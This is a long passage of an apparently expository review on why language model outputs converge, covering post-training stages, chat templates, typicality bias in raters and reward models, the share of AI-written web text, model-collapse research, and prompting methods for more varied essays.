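Fortier and colleagues compared versions of four open models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families at successive stages of training. Each version answered each of the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers at each stage.

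A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence of repeated ideas, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same level for answers that expressed different ideas. Fortier and colleagues also left the pretrained model out of this comparison because it continues text and doesn't reliably answer requests. The comparison therefore can't show whether fine-tuning created the similarity or only revealed it.

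To find out which, they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 1,000 examples whose content they controlled. They then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. In the first version, 30 examples were metaphors of the form "X is a Y", but none concerned those five topics. The model's answers still favoured one image for four of the five.

Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the image that was already most common, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1% to 12%. They also tried food images that the model had never produced, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". None of these became common, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

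Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned the implausible metaphor for time after seeing five to seven copies, less than 1% of the small training set. Developers fine-tune on millions of examples, so a habit found in 1% of them would appear tens of thousands of times.

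The pretrained models provide more direct evidence. When Llama completed "Here is a metaphor about time" on its own, its images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Under the same prompt, the pretrained versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly called time a thief (85% and 76%). All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. So a pretrained model can converge as soon as the text sounds like a chatbot. However, recent pretraining data probably include many chatbot replies, and the models may have learned from them what an assistant's metaphor usually looks like.

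In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found a similar pattern by asking 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts. When the prompt was "Name a tree", 95% of the answers were "oak", compared with 31% of first responses in a survey of American students. The favourites aren't simply the most common words. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but the models almost always answered "carrot" when asked for a vegetable.

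Parikh also examined the probabilities that pretrained models gave to the most popular answers in each category. Among these answers, the models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, left this share at 68% but raised the favourite's average probability among those answers from 44% to 58%, so the model chose it more often.

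There was at least one exception. The pretrained OLMo never chose "serendipity", the most common choice across the 105 models, when asked roughly 200 times to pick any word. After fine-tuning, it chose the word 14% of the time, though later training stages reduced this to 2%.

### What the later stages remove

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much of a pretrained model's variety survives each stage of post-training. The study used 13 versions of Olmo 3, whose developers trained it along three lines. The Think line writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. The RL-Zero line skips fine-tuning and preference training, applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories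 and questions on contested topics.

The table shows the change in the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance.

| Training line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

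The Instruct line was fine-tuned from the Think model rather than from the pretrained model. The Think model had already lost 62% of the variety in its own fine-tuning, and the second round restored some of it, likely because the Think training examples came from only two models while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports that fine-tuned models can be more varied than the texts they are meant to imitate.

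But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included written reasoning. No version changed only the number of sources, so the benefit of having more is plausible but untested. The advantage also didn't last, because preference training removed much more variety from the Instruct line and left the two lines almost equally uniform.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but its output was considerably worse than that of Think and Instruct. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An automatic judge rated its stories no better than the pretrained model's, but preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

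Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. Less than 10% remained in one programming test, but 83% remained in a test of following instructions. Opinion essays can't be divided into correct and incorrect this way, so an essay that wanders off the question still adds to the measured variety, though few readers would mind losing it.

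The results on contested topics are the closest to opinion writing. On one set of questions about such topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety, as measured by embeddings. But according to a program that checks for contradictions, Think's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think was taking different sides or was just inconsistent.

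They also tested whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing. Suppressing the written reasoning made many answers worse and restored almost no variety, though stories became slightly more varied. Users therefore can't expect more varied essays from turning off a model's reasoning.

All these figures measure how similar one model's answers are to each other. Qiu and colleagues also compared the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models with each other after the same training stages. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference training brought the two models' answers about a third closer, but their opening and closing formulas and use of headings became less alike. The same institute developed both families, so models from competing developers may not converge as much.

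Later training can also make a model more varied. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built from the same pretrained model. The earlier one gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the later one did so in 7.

### Chat formatting

Chatbot software wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small instruction-tuned models nine tasks with and without the template. The tasks were story completion, short answers, and open requests for news, travel destinations and books.

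Answers were less varied with the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, the average embedding distance between Llama 3's continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety compared with the bare instruction. Choosing words more randomly increased variety less when the template was present. For one set of story prompts, asking a Llama model to be creative raised the distance only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare instruction.

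Yun and colleagues suggest that the markers trigger behaviour the model learned during fine-tuning. With the template, the model concentrated its probability on fewer next words. This is consistent with the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." on the pretrained models.

But removing the template may also stop the model from answering the user. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models openings such as "Let's think step by step." With a template, the models often asked what the user wanted to think about. Without one, they wrote about subjects from programming to religion, and some got stuck repeating a phrase. The range of topics was wider partly because the models were no longer responding to a user.

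One of Yun and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They fine-tuned a model without a template and then used it without one. On two of the three story tasks, its variety scores (0.40 and 0.39) were much closer to those of the usual template model (0.36 and 0.38) than to those of a template-trained model given a bare instruction (0.47 and 0.46). For those tasks, much of the extra variety seems to come from using a model in a format it wasn't trained on. On factual questions, however, the model trained without a template was at least as varied as the template-trained model given a bare instruction.

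### Rewards for familiar answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of variety to the people whose preferences train the models. They argue that these raters have a typicality bias, a systematic preference for familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the evidence is that raters tended to choose the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct. If so, a model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn their bias.

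A short calculation shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Besides rewarding preferred answers, preference training usually penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Let a be the strength of the raters' bias and b the strength of that penalty. Then the best strategy for the model is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a ÷ b) × exp(quality ÷ b)

Suppose a model has three equally good arguments against a sugar tax and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If a equals b, the exponent is 2, and the most common argument rises to 66% while the rarest falls to 11%. If a is three times b, the exponent is 4, and the shares become 87%, 11% and 2%, even though no rater thinks the first argument is better than the others.

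However, a text can be typical because of its smooth phrasing and still make an unusual argument, so the bias could standardise the prose more than the ideas. Kim and colleagues tested the arguments more directly by using six automatic evaluators on opinion essays. Two were reward models trained on human preferences, the kind used to score answers during preference training. Three were language models acting as judges, one of which scored argument quality. The sixth was a reward model for creative writing.

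In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument also appeared in another essay to essays whose main argument was unique. They made this comparison separately for human essays and for essays that models wrote when asked for variety. The table shows the percentage of debates in which each evaluator favoured the shared arguments.

| Evaluator | Human essays | Generated essays |
|---|---|---|
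| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| Judge following the MT-Bench test | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Judge following the WildBench test | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Judge of argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Reward model for creative writing | 59.3% (not significant) | 61.8% |

All six evaluators favoured the shared arguments in both sets of essays, and five did so by a statistically significant margin in both. The preference also held when they scored only the main argument, so it can't come entirely from better writing in the rest of the essay.

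The shared arguments may still be better on average, and the judge of argument quality favoured them too. Skywork favoured them more strongly than that judge did, which could mean that Skywork rewards an argument's popularity as well as its quality, but the two evaluators differ in too many ways to be sure. Human ratings of the same essays would let researchers check whether a reward model still prefers the shared argument when readers consider both arguments equally good.

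The developers of the five models that generated the essays may not have used any of these evaluators. The test therefore shows that common preference scores create an incentive to repeat popular arguments, but it does not show that this incentive caused the convergence in the *Times* debates.

Of the experiments on causes described here, only these evaluator tests used opinion essays. The work on inserted examples used metaphors, Parikh's models answered in single words, and the template experiments used stories and brief replies. Karouzos and colleagues included contested questions, but only as some of many tasks. A preference for "river" over "sandwich" may well resemble a preference for the middle position on cleanliness, but an essay leaves far more room for variation than a metaphor.

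The causes could also affect different kinds of convergence. A bias towards the most likely answer would strengthen the most common argument on each question, but those arguments may have nothing in common across questions. If raters like a balanced tone or a practical proposal whatever the subject, training would spread that habit across topics. None of these experiments tests the second possibility.

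### Three trends that seem to disagree

Three recent studies of whether models are converging more over time seem to contradict each other. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) report that different providers' answers have become more alike. Qiu and colleagues found that models became less alike on most of the measures that changed, and Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more varied claims.

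| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 68 from 12 providers, 2023 to 2026 | 15 open models from 5 families, 2024 to 2026 | 27 from 4 families, late 2022 to 2025 |
| Prompts | 110 creative or open-ended prompts, each answered once | 279 open-ended prompts, each answered at least 30 times | 200 different requests on each of 155 topics |
| Comparison | Different providers' answers to one prompt | Answers to one prompt, within and between models | All the claims one model makes on a topic |
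| Measure | Embedding distance | 25 measures of content and form | Effective number of claims |
| Trend | More alike between providers | More alike within models, less alike between them on 14 of 21 measures | More varied within models, except for Qwen |

Patel and colleagues found the larger change in a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, where the average distance between providers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep providers with many models from dominating, they repeatedly picked one model per provider in each period, and the distance fell in all 1,000 repetitions. The decline is therefore well supported for these models, though each gave only one answer per prompt. Some of the early distance may also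 have come from weak answers that newer models no longer give.

Qiu and colleagues agree with them on the same kind of measure. In their study, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026. But of the 21 other measures that changed significantly between models, 14 rose. The distance increased by 169.0% for closing formulas, 85.1% for opening formulas and 78.0% for vocabulary variety. Newer models seem to give answers with more similar overall content but increasingly different openings, endings and vocabulary.

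Some measures of content rose too, including the sentence-matching distance, which increased by 9.6%. Part of this increase may come from differences in length, which grew by 31.5%, because a long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one.

Wright and colleagues pooled each model's answers to different requests on a topic, and they didn't compare models with one another. Qiu and colleagues instead compared repeated answers to the same request, and found that models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. A model's answers to the same request can become more alike while its answers to different requests become more varied, as in this invented example about zoos, where each answer makes two claims.

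| Request and run | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, first run | Protects species; educates children | Protects species; educates children |
| Essay, second run | Protects species; cages are cruel | Protects species; educates children |
| Briefing, first run | Protects species; educates children | Cages are cruel; upkeep is costly |
| Briefing, second run | Protects species; cages are cruel | Cages are cruel; upkeep is costly |
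| Claims repeated between runs | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Effective number of claims | 2.83 | 4 |

The newer model repeats itself exactly when given the same request, but it makes more varied claims overall because it responds more to the kind of text requested. If another company's new model made the same claims with a different opening and vocabulary, the two companies' answers could be both closer by embedding similarity and further apart in wording than their older models' answers were.

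The choice of models also matters. The newest models Wright and colleagues tested date from 2025, so their results would not show a later reversal. Patel and colleagues found that the decline on the *Artificial Hivemind* requests was clearest among models released from 2025 onwards.

Models from different providers have also moved in different directions. Parikh scored each model by how rarely other models gave the same answers. Across releases, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers. Claude models did too at first, but several fifth-generation models moved away again. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no clear trend across the six main providers. An average can therefore depend heavily on which companies a study includes.

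The trend in OpenAI's models depends on the task. They became more conformist in Parikh's one-word test, but GPT-5 had one of the largest increases in the variety of claims in Wright and colleagues' study.

None of the three trend studies counts the arguments in opinion essays or compares a model's answers on different questions. A direct test would give the *Times* debate questions to several generations of the same model families. This is still possible for open models because anyone can download the old versions. Researchers could then compare how often each generation's main arguments are unique within a debate and how often its reasons recur in other debates.

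## What happens when later models train on such essays

Newer models learn partly from text that older models wrote, so convergence could reinforce itself. If someone publishes a generated essay on the web, a crawler may collect it for a later model's pretraining data, along with text by people and by other companies' models. The later model's developer usually can't tell which pages a model wrote. A developer may also have a model write texts specifically for training. Examples include Cosmopedia and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The developer then knows the source of every text and can choose the questions and instructions, but one model's habits can appear throughout the collection.

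In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) expect generated web text to mainly affect pretraining, because developers mostly use newly generated data or practice tasks in the later stages. Essays on the web would then have little effect on fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model could still pick up the writing patterns of whichever model wrote its training examples.

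### How much published text comes from models

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training data. Dolezal's team sampled new websites from the Internet Archive, and *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) audited newspapers. All four studies relied at least partly on detectors made by the company Pangram.

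| Texts | Date | Share with detected AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | about 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only web pages | August 2026 | 32.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English web pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English web pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
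| New English websites | mid-2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| US newspaper articles | summer 2025 | 9.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| Opinion pieces in three leading US newspapers | summer 2025 | 4.6% | Russell and colleagues |
| News articles in the same three newspapers | summer 2025 | 0.7% | Russell and colleagues |

The estimates of 32.8% and 10% for English pages are hard to reconcile, since both teams used the same free detector. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and corrected for errors, including missed AI text. But the shared detector caught about 72.5% of fully generated English text in tests, so correcting for misses alone would raise 10% only to about 14%. The teams probably also used different thresholds for flagging a page. Among pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in one study and only about 1% of .com pages in the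 other. The 32.8% figure is probably the better estimate of pages where a model did any writing or editing, and the 10% figure is probably the better estimate of pages with strong signs of it.

Developers filter and weight the text they collect, so neither figure is the share of AI text in any particular model's training data. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the web's most heavily linked sites and 27.5% of pages on the least linked. A developer who favours well-known sites would therefore collect less AI text.

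Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. False alarms can't explain the rise, because the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 pieces from before December 2022. Guest contributors accounted for most of the AI use, while veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%.

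Most of the flagged opinion pieces (86.5%) mixed passages that looked human with passages that looked generated. The detector can't show who thought of the argument, so it would flag a senator who had a model polish a speech just as it would one who asked the model for the argument. The figures are also more than a year old, and the share of flagged pieces was rising quickly. Still, as of 2025, the opinion pieces in these newspapers were overwhelmingly written by people. Common Crawl may contain few of these pieces, since Pew Research Center notes that sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented there.

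### What the generated web pages have in common

Dolezal and colleagues measured the embedding similarity of random pairs of websites. Pairs of AI-written or AI-assisted sites had an average similarity of 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other sites. This is a comparison across topics, since two random sites rarely cover the same subject. But the difference isn't evidence that the sites give the same reasons, because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, and people could be using models to write about a narrower range of subjects, such as marketing.

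The same researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and how similar the writing styles were, but with only 33 monthly samples, they could easily have missed a modest one. Changes in particular phrasings are easier to detect. Bestvater and colleagues report that, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common between early 2023 and 2026, though they remain rare.

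*SlopShape* (2026) offers some evidence on structure from company blog posts written by people and by five models. The human posts tended to have rare structures, with an average rarity score of 0.83, while the models' posts averaged 0.44 and tended to share common ones. If the collection held more generated posts than human ones, that alone would make the models' structures look common. But a classifier that used only structural features also separated human from generated posts almost perfectly for companies outside its training data, so the differences weren't specific to a few companies.

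### Text that people publish is changing too

Mixing in human text restores variety only if that text is varied. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Most were Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, which the researchers tracked month by month. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured how much the scores varied.

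After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell in the stories, abstracts and news articles. It was already falling in the abstracts, but began to fall faster. Changes in the share of text attributed to AI helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The data end in November 2024, or a year earlier for news, so they miss the recent growth in AI use.

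The researchers also got better evidence of the cause from an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50% across models and datasets. Most rewrites kept the original content, at least as measured by embedding similarity, which exceeded 0.95 in 87% of cases. That measure can miss a small edit that reverses a conclusion, but the finding is clearly about style, not about people making fewer arguments.

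The monthly samples include text that models wrote, so they don't show that people's unaided writing has become more alike. But to a developer collecting training data, an essay that a model has polished looks like a human essay if it carries a person's name. It may add the writer's own argument to the data but less variety of style than the first draft would have.

### How a rare argument disappears

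If an argument appears in a share p of essays, the chance that none of n independent essays contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose 100 people write about library fines, and two argue that nobody could enforce the fines. A model that reproduced the shares exactly would include this argument in 2% of its essays, and the chance that none of 100 essays contained it would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the model overproduced common arguments and included this one in only 0.5% of its essays, the chance would be 61%.

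The next model may learn only from those 100 generated essays, or from the generated and human essays together. The table shows the chance that the rare argument is missing from each model's 100 essays, if every model makes it either as often as it appears in the training text or a quarter as often.

| Essays | Models copy the shares | Models make the rare argument a quarter as often |
|---|---|---|
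| First model, trained on the human essays | 13% | 61% |
| Second model, trained only on the first model's essays | 28% | 90% |
| Second model, trained on the human essays and the first model's | 16% | 73% |

Even unbiased models lose rare arguments by chance. If the first model's essays happen to leave out a rare argument, a second model trained only on those essays has no example to copy. Keeping the human essays in the training data guarantees the second model the two examples they contain.

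But keeping them doesn't stop the argument from becoming rarer. If developers keep adding batches of 100 generated essays, and each model makes the argument a quarter as often as its training text does, the argument's expected share of the whole collection falls from 2% to about 0.4% after nine batches. The collection still contains the argument, but a model trained on it would hardly ever make that argument.

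Larger collections of essays make it less likely that a rare argument is lost by chance, but they don't correct a persistent bias against it. An argument that a model makes in 0.5% of its essays is practically certain to appear somewhere in 10,000 of them. But if four more models followed, each learning only from the one before and making the argument a quarter as often, the fifth model would make it about once in 51,000 essays. There would be an 82% chance that none of 10,000 essays from that model included it.

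The reduction to a quarter is an assumption, and real models don't simply copy the shares in their training text. A model trained on text about unenforceable parking rules might produce the same objection to library fines even if its training text contained no example of it. The calculation shows how convergence could build up, but the actual speed depends on how often models produce rare arguments and how often they produce ones that have disappeared from the training text.

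### The model-collapse debate

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the wider problem to public attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. The disappearing argument about library fines would be an example of early collapse.

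*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language experiment from an earlier version of that work. The experiment trained a small model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, then trained successive versions on their predecessors' output. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then partly recovered and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

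Many of the early experiments discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested keeping it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error in predicting unseen stories rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Having more text explains only part of the benefit, because models trained on an equally large collection of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

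They also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model, in which every round adds some error. The table shows how the errors add up, relative to the first model's error.

| What each new model learns from | Total error | After 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| The last model's output | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 |
| The last model's output, in growing amounts | roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | about 2.9 |
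| The original data and all output so far | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | about 1.5 |

The first two sums grow without limit, although the second does so very slowly. The third never exceeds about 1.65, however many models follow.

Average error can stay low while rare content disappears, because rare content contributes little to the average. In the same study, image models trained on accumulating pictures of faces still produced both men and women but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. For the text models, the researchers measured only prediction error and printed a few sample stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment did not test whether keeping human essays preserves human arguments.

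Later theoretical work shows that this reassurance has limits. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, if the models meet some standard statistical assumptions and the samples are large enough. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even without collapse, a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data. Developers can also add new real data in every round, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) discusses. A survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that careful accumulation can prevent the catastrophic outcomes, but that generated data still cause problems as models grow.

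### Catastrophe and the loss of rare content

*Position* is the main critique of the catastrophic forecasts, and its lead author also worked on the accumulation experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 earlier papers, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase and the loss of rare data. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called the increase collapse, while another cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

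Critics mainly object that experiments that replace all the old training data are a poor guide to what will happen, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better.

They also consider how long total collapse would take in a model that repeatedly samples from its own output, as in the "copy the shares" column above. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the starting distribution. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

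That is a good argument against total collapse, but it is much less reassuring about opinion essays. Total collapse means only one possible output remains, and rare arguments would vanish long before that. The relevant data is also much smaller than a quadrillion tokens, because a local question about library fines may have only a hundred essays written about it. The calculation also assumes the models have no bias towards common answers, but real models seem to have one.

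Schaeffer and colleagues agree that losing rare content is a real danger. They expect some of it to disappear but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had worked out how keeping old data affects any kind of collapse other than rising average error. The best-supported reassurance is therefore about average error, which is a poor guide to whether models will keep making unusual arguments.

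### What repeated training does to language

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) directly measures variety in model-written text, on tasks that include writing stories and scientific abstracts. The first models learned from human text, and later ones learned only from text generated by earlier models. Most measures of linguistic diversity declined over the rounds, and variety of sentence structure fell especially sharply. The decline eventually appeared even in tasks that allow less freedom than storytelling.

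Perplexity fell at the same time, which the paper interprets as the models overfitting and losing rare content. A developer who tracked only perplexity might have thought that training was going well. The paper suggests that training on generated text reduces variety of form more than variety of content. If this also holds for opinion essays, repeated training would make their sentences more alike before it narrowed their arguments. But the models are old, none of the tasks involved arguing for a position, and the paper presents the difference between form and content as a belief rather than a measured result.

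Variety in the training text can also affect how well later models perform. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated some of their stories at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model stick to its most likely words, and others at 1.0. When each new collection replaced the last, the error rose faster with the less varied stories. But more randomness isn't always better, because some of the wording it produces is nonsense. Hodel and West (2025) found in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* that raising the temperature to 2.0 sharply increased perplexity in the early rounds.

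### Several models learning from one another

Most collapse experiments follow a single line of models, but the web contains text from many models. In their main experiments, Hodel and West compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. The models in each group started as copies of the same pretrained model, but each was trained on a different part of a set of Wikipedia articles. The researchers then mixed the group's output, divided it equally among the models and repeated the process for ten rounds. The total amount of text was the same for every group, so each model in the group of 16 received only a sixteenth of it.

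A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but over all ten rounds, the group of four models had the lowest average perplexity on real Wikipedia text. With a larger version of the OPT model, the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped, especially for the single model, but barely changed how many models worked best.

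Hodel and West suggest that models trained on different text can correct each other's errors. Part of the benefit may also come from each model in a larger group training on a smaller amount of bad text per round. Hodel and West report that neither the amount of text per model nor several other factors they tested can fully explain the differences.

I would be cautious about applying this to models from competing companies. The study measures the variety of models with an effective number that counts every model as completely different, so sixteen models with nearly identical opinions would still score 16. If five chatbots all recommend moderation in cleanliness, training them on each other's essays would do little to correct them on that question. Perplexity on Wikipedia measures how well a model predicts encyclopaedia text, not how many arguments it can make. The experiment is a good reason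 to study groups of models, but it doesn't show that using several chatbots would preserve rare arguments.

### Many topics can still teach one kind of essay

Covering many topics may not give training essays enough variety, because the same conclusions and arguments can recur across topics. Suppose a model writes one essay on each of 10,000 questions, ending 40% of them with a compromise and appealing to transparency in 30%. The next model's training data would contain 4,000 compromises and 3,000 appeals to transparency. An idea specific to one question, such as raising entrance fees at crowded national parks, might appear once or not at all. Adding more questions would increase the number of compromises and appeals to transparency proportionally.

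Common measures could easily miss the problem, because essays on unrelated subjects have low embedding similarity and use many different words. Varied instructions don't ensure varied grammar, since OLMo repeated grammatical templates in the texts it wrote from Cosmopedia's instructions.

No one has tested whether such essays would make the next model more repetitive. It might copy the 40% share of compromises without increasing it, and human essays elsewhere in its training data might offset the habit. A direct test would fine-tune three copies of a pretrained model. The first two would train on essays about the same 10,000 questions, matched for length and quality. The first copy's essays would keep a single model's usual outlines and reasons, while the second's would vary them as much as human essays do. The third copy would train on the same number of equally varied essays, but on only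 1,000 questions. Researchers would then ask all three about new questions and count how often the same outlines, endings and reasons recur. If the third copy repeated itself less than the first, variety of form and reasons would matter more than the number of topics.

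## Producing and checking a more varied set of essays

Several methods can make a set of generated essays more varied, whether the essays are for readers or for training another model. Each method mostly affects one or two of the four levels. Nearly all the experiments compare answers to the same request, so there is little evidence on whether these methods also make essays on different questions less alike.

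### Rewording the request

The easiest method is to change the instructions. In their critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording asked for a creative metaphor, another for an original one without clichés, and a third for one from an unexpected domain. The fourth cast the model as a poet known for startling images, and the fifth told it to consider what most models would write and then do something different. Each model answered every version 50 times per topic.

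They measured variety partly by effective rank, which is the number of equally important directions that would account for the spread of a set of embeddings. The poet prompt raised it the most, from 43.7 to 120.2 (a 175% increase) for the pooled answers of all 15 models. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt's metaphors were about a quarter shorter than the originals.

The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 sort samples of 100 answers per topic by their core idea. With the poet prompt, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not significant. One diversity score can therefore nearly triple without a clear increase in distinct ideas. The same could easily happen with essays. If ten essays all argue that a sugar tax hurts the poor, but one opens in a bakery and another at a football match, their embeddings may still point in many directions.

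The idea count would also miss dozens of one-off ideas, because it included an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it. Under the two rewordings tested, the share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may contain new ideas or just unusual phrasing. The poet prompt also reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to 34%, but it is unclear whether it added other ideas or whether the quality stayed the same.

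### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers, each with a probability, and can require every probability to be below 10%. Zhang and colleagues reason that a request for one joke gets the model's favourite joke, while a request for a distribution gets something closer to the range it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by embedding distance. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

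| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all the gain. Two later studies also suggest that the probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that they made little difference on simple questions with many correct answers. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that plain lists often beat the other existing methods once the number of answers per list was tuned. The main benefit may come from letting the model see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) reports more diversity at comparable quality whether a model lists its answers in one go or gives them one after another.

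The best evidence on essays comes from Kim and colleagues, whose "diversified" prompt asked for a list without probabilities. The prompt varied the main arguments considerably but barely changed the structure. Geng and colleagues say that lists also work less well for long texts, because fewer long texts fit into one response.

Their own method uses random choices instead. The model first names the decisions that will shape its answer, then lists options for the first one. A random number generator picks an option, and the model lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. For an essay, the method could vary the side, the main reason, the kind of evidence and the ending. On open-ended chat requests, about 55 answers produced this way by Claude Opus 4.8 were as varied as 256 answers from lists. When the model made the choices itself, the diversity score fell from 10.61 to 5.34,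 because it favoured options near the middle of its lists.

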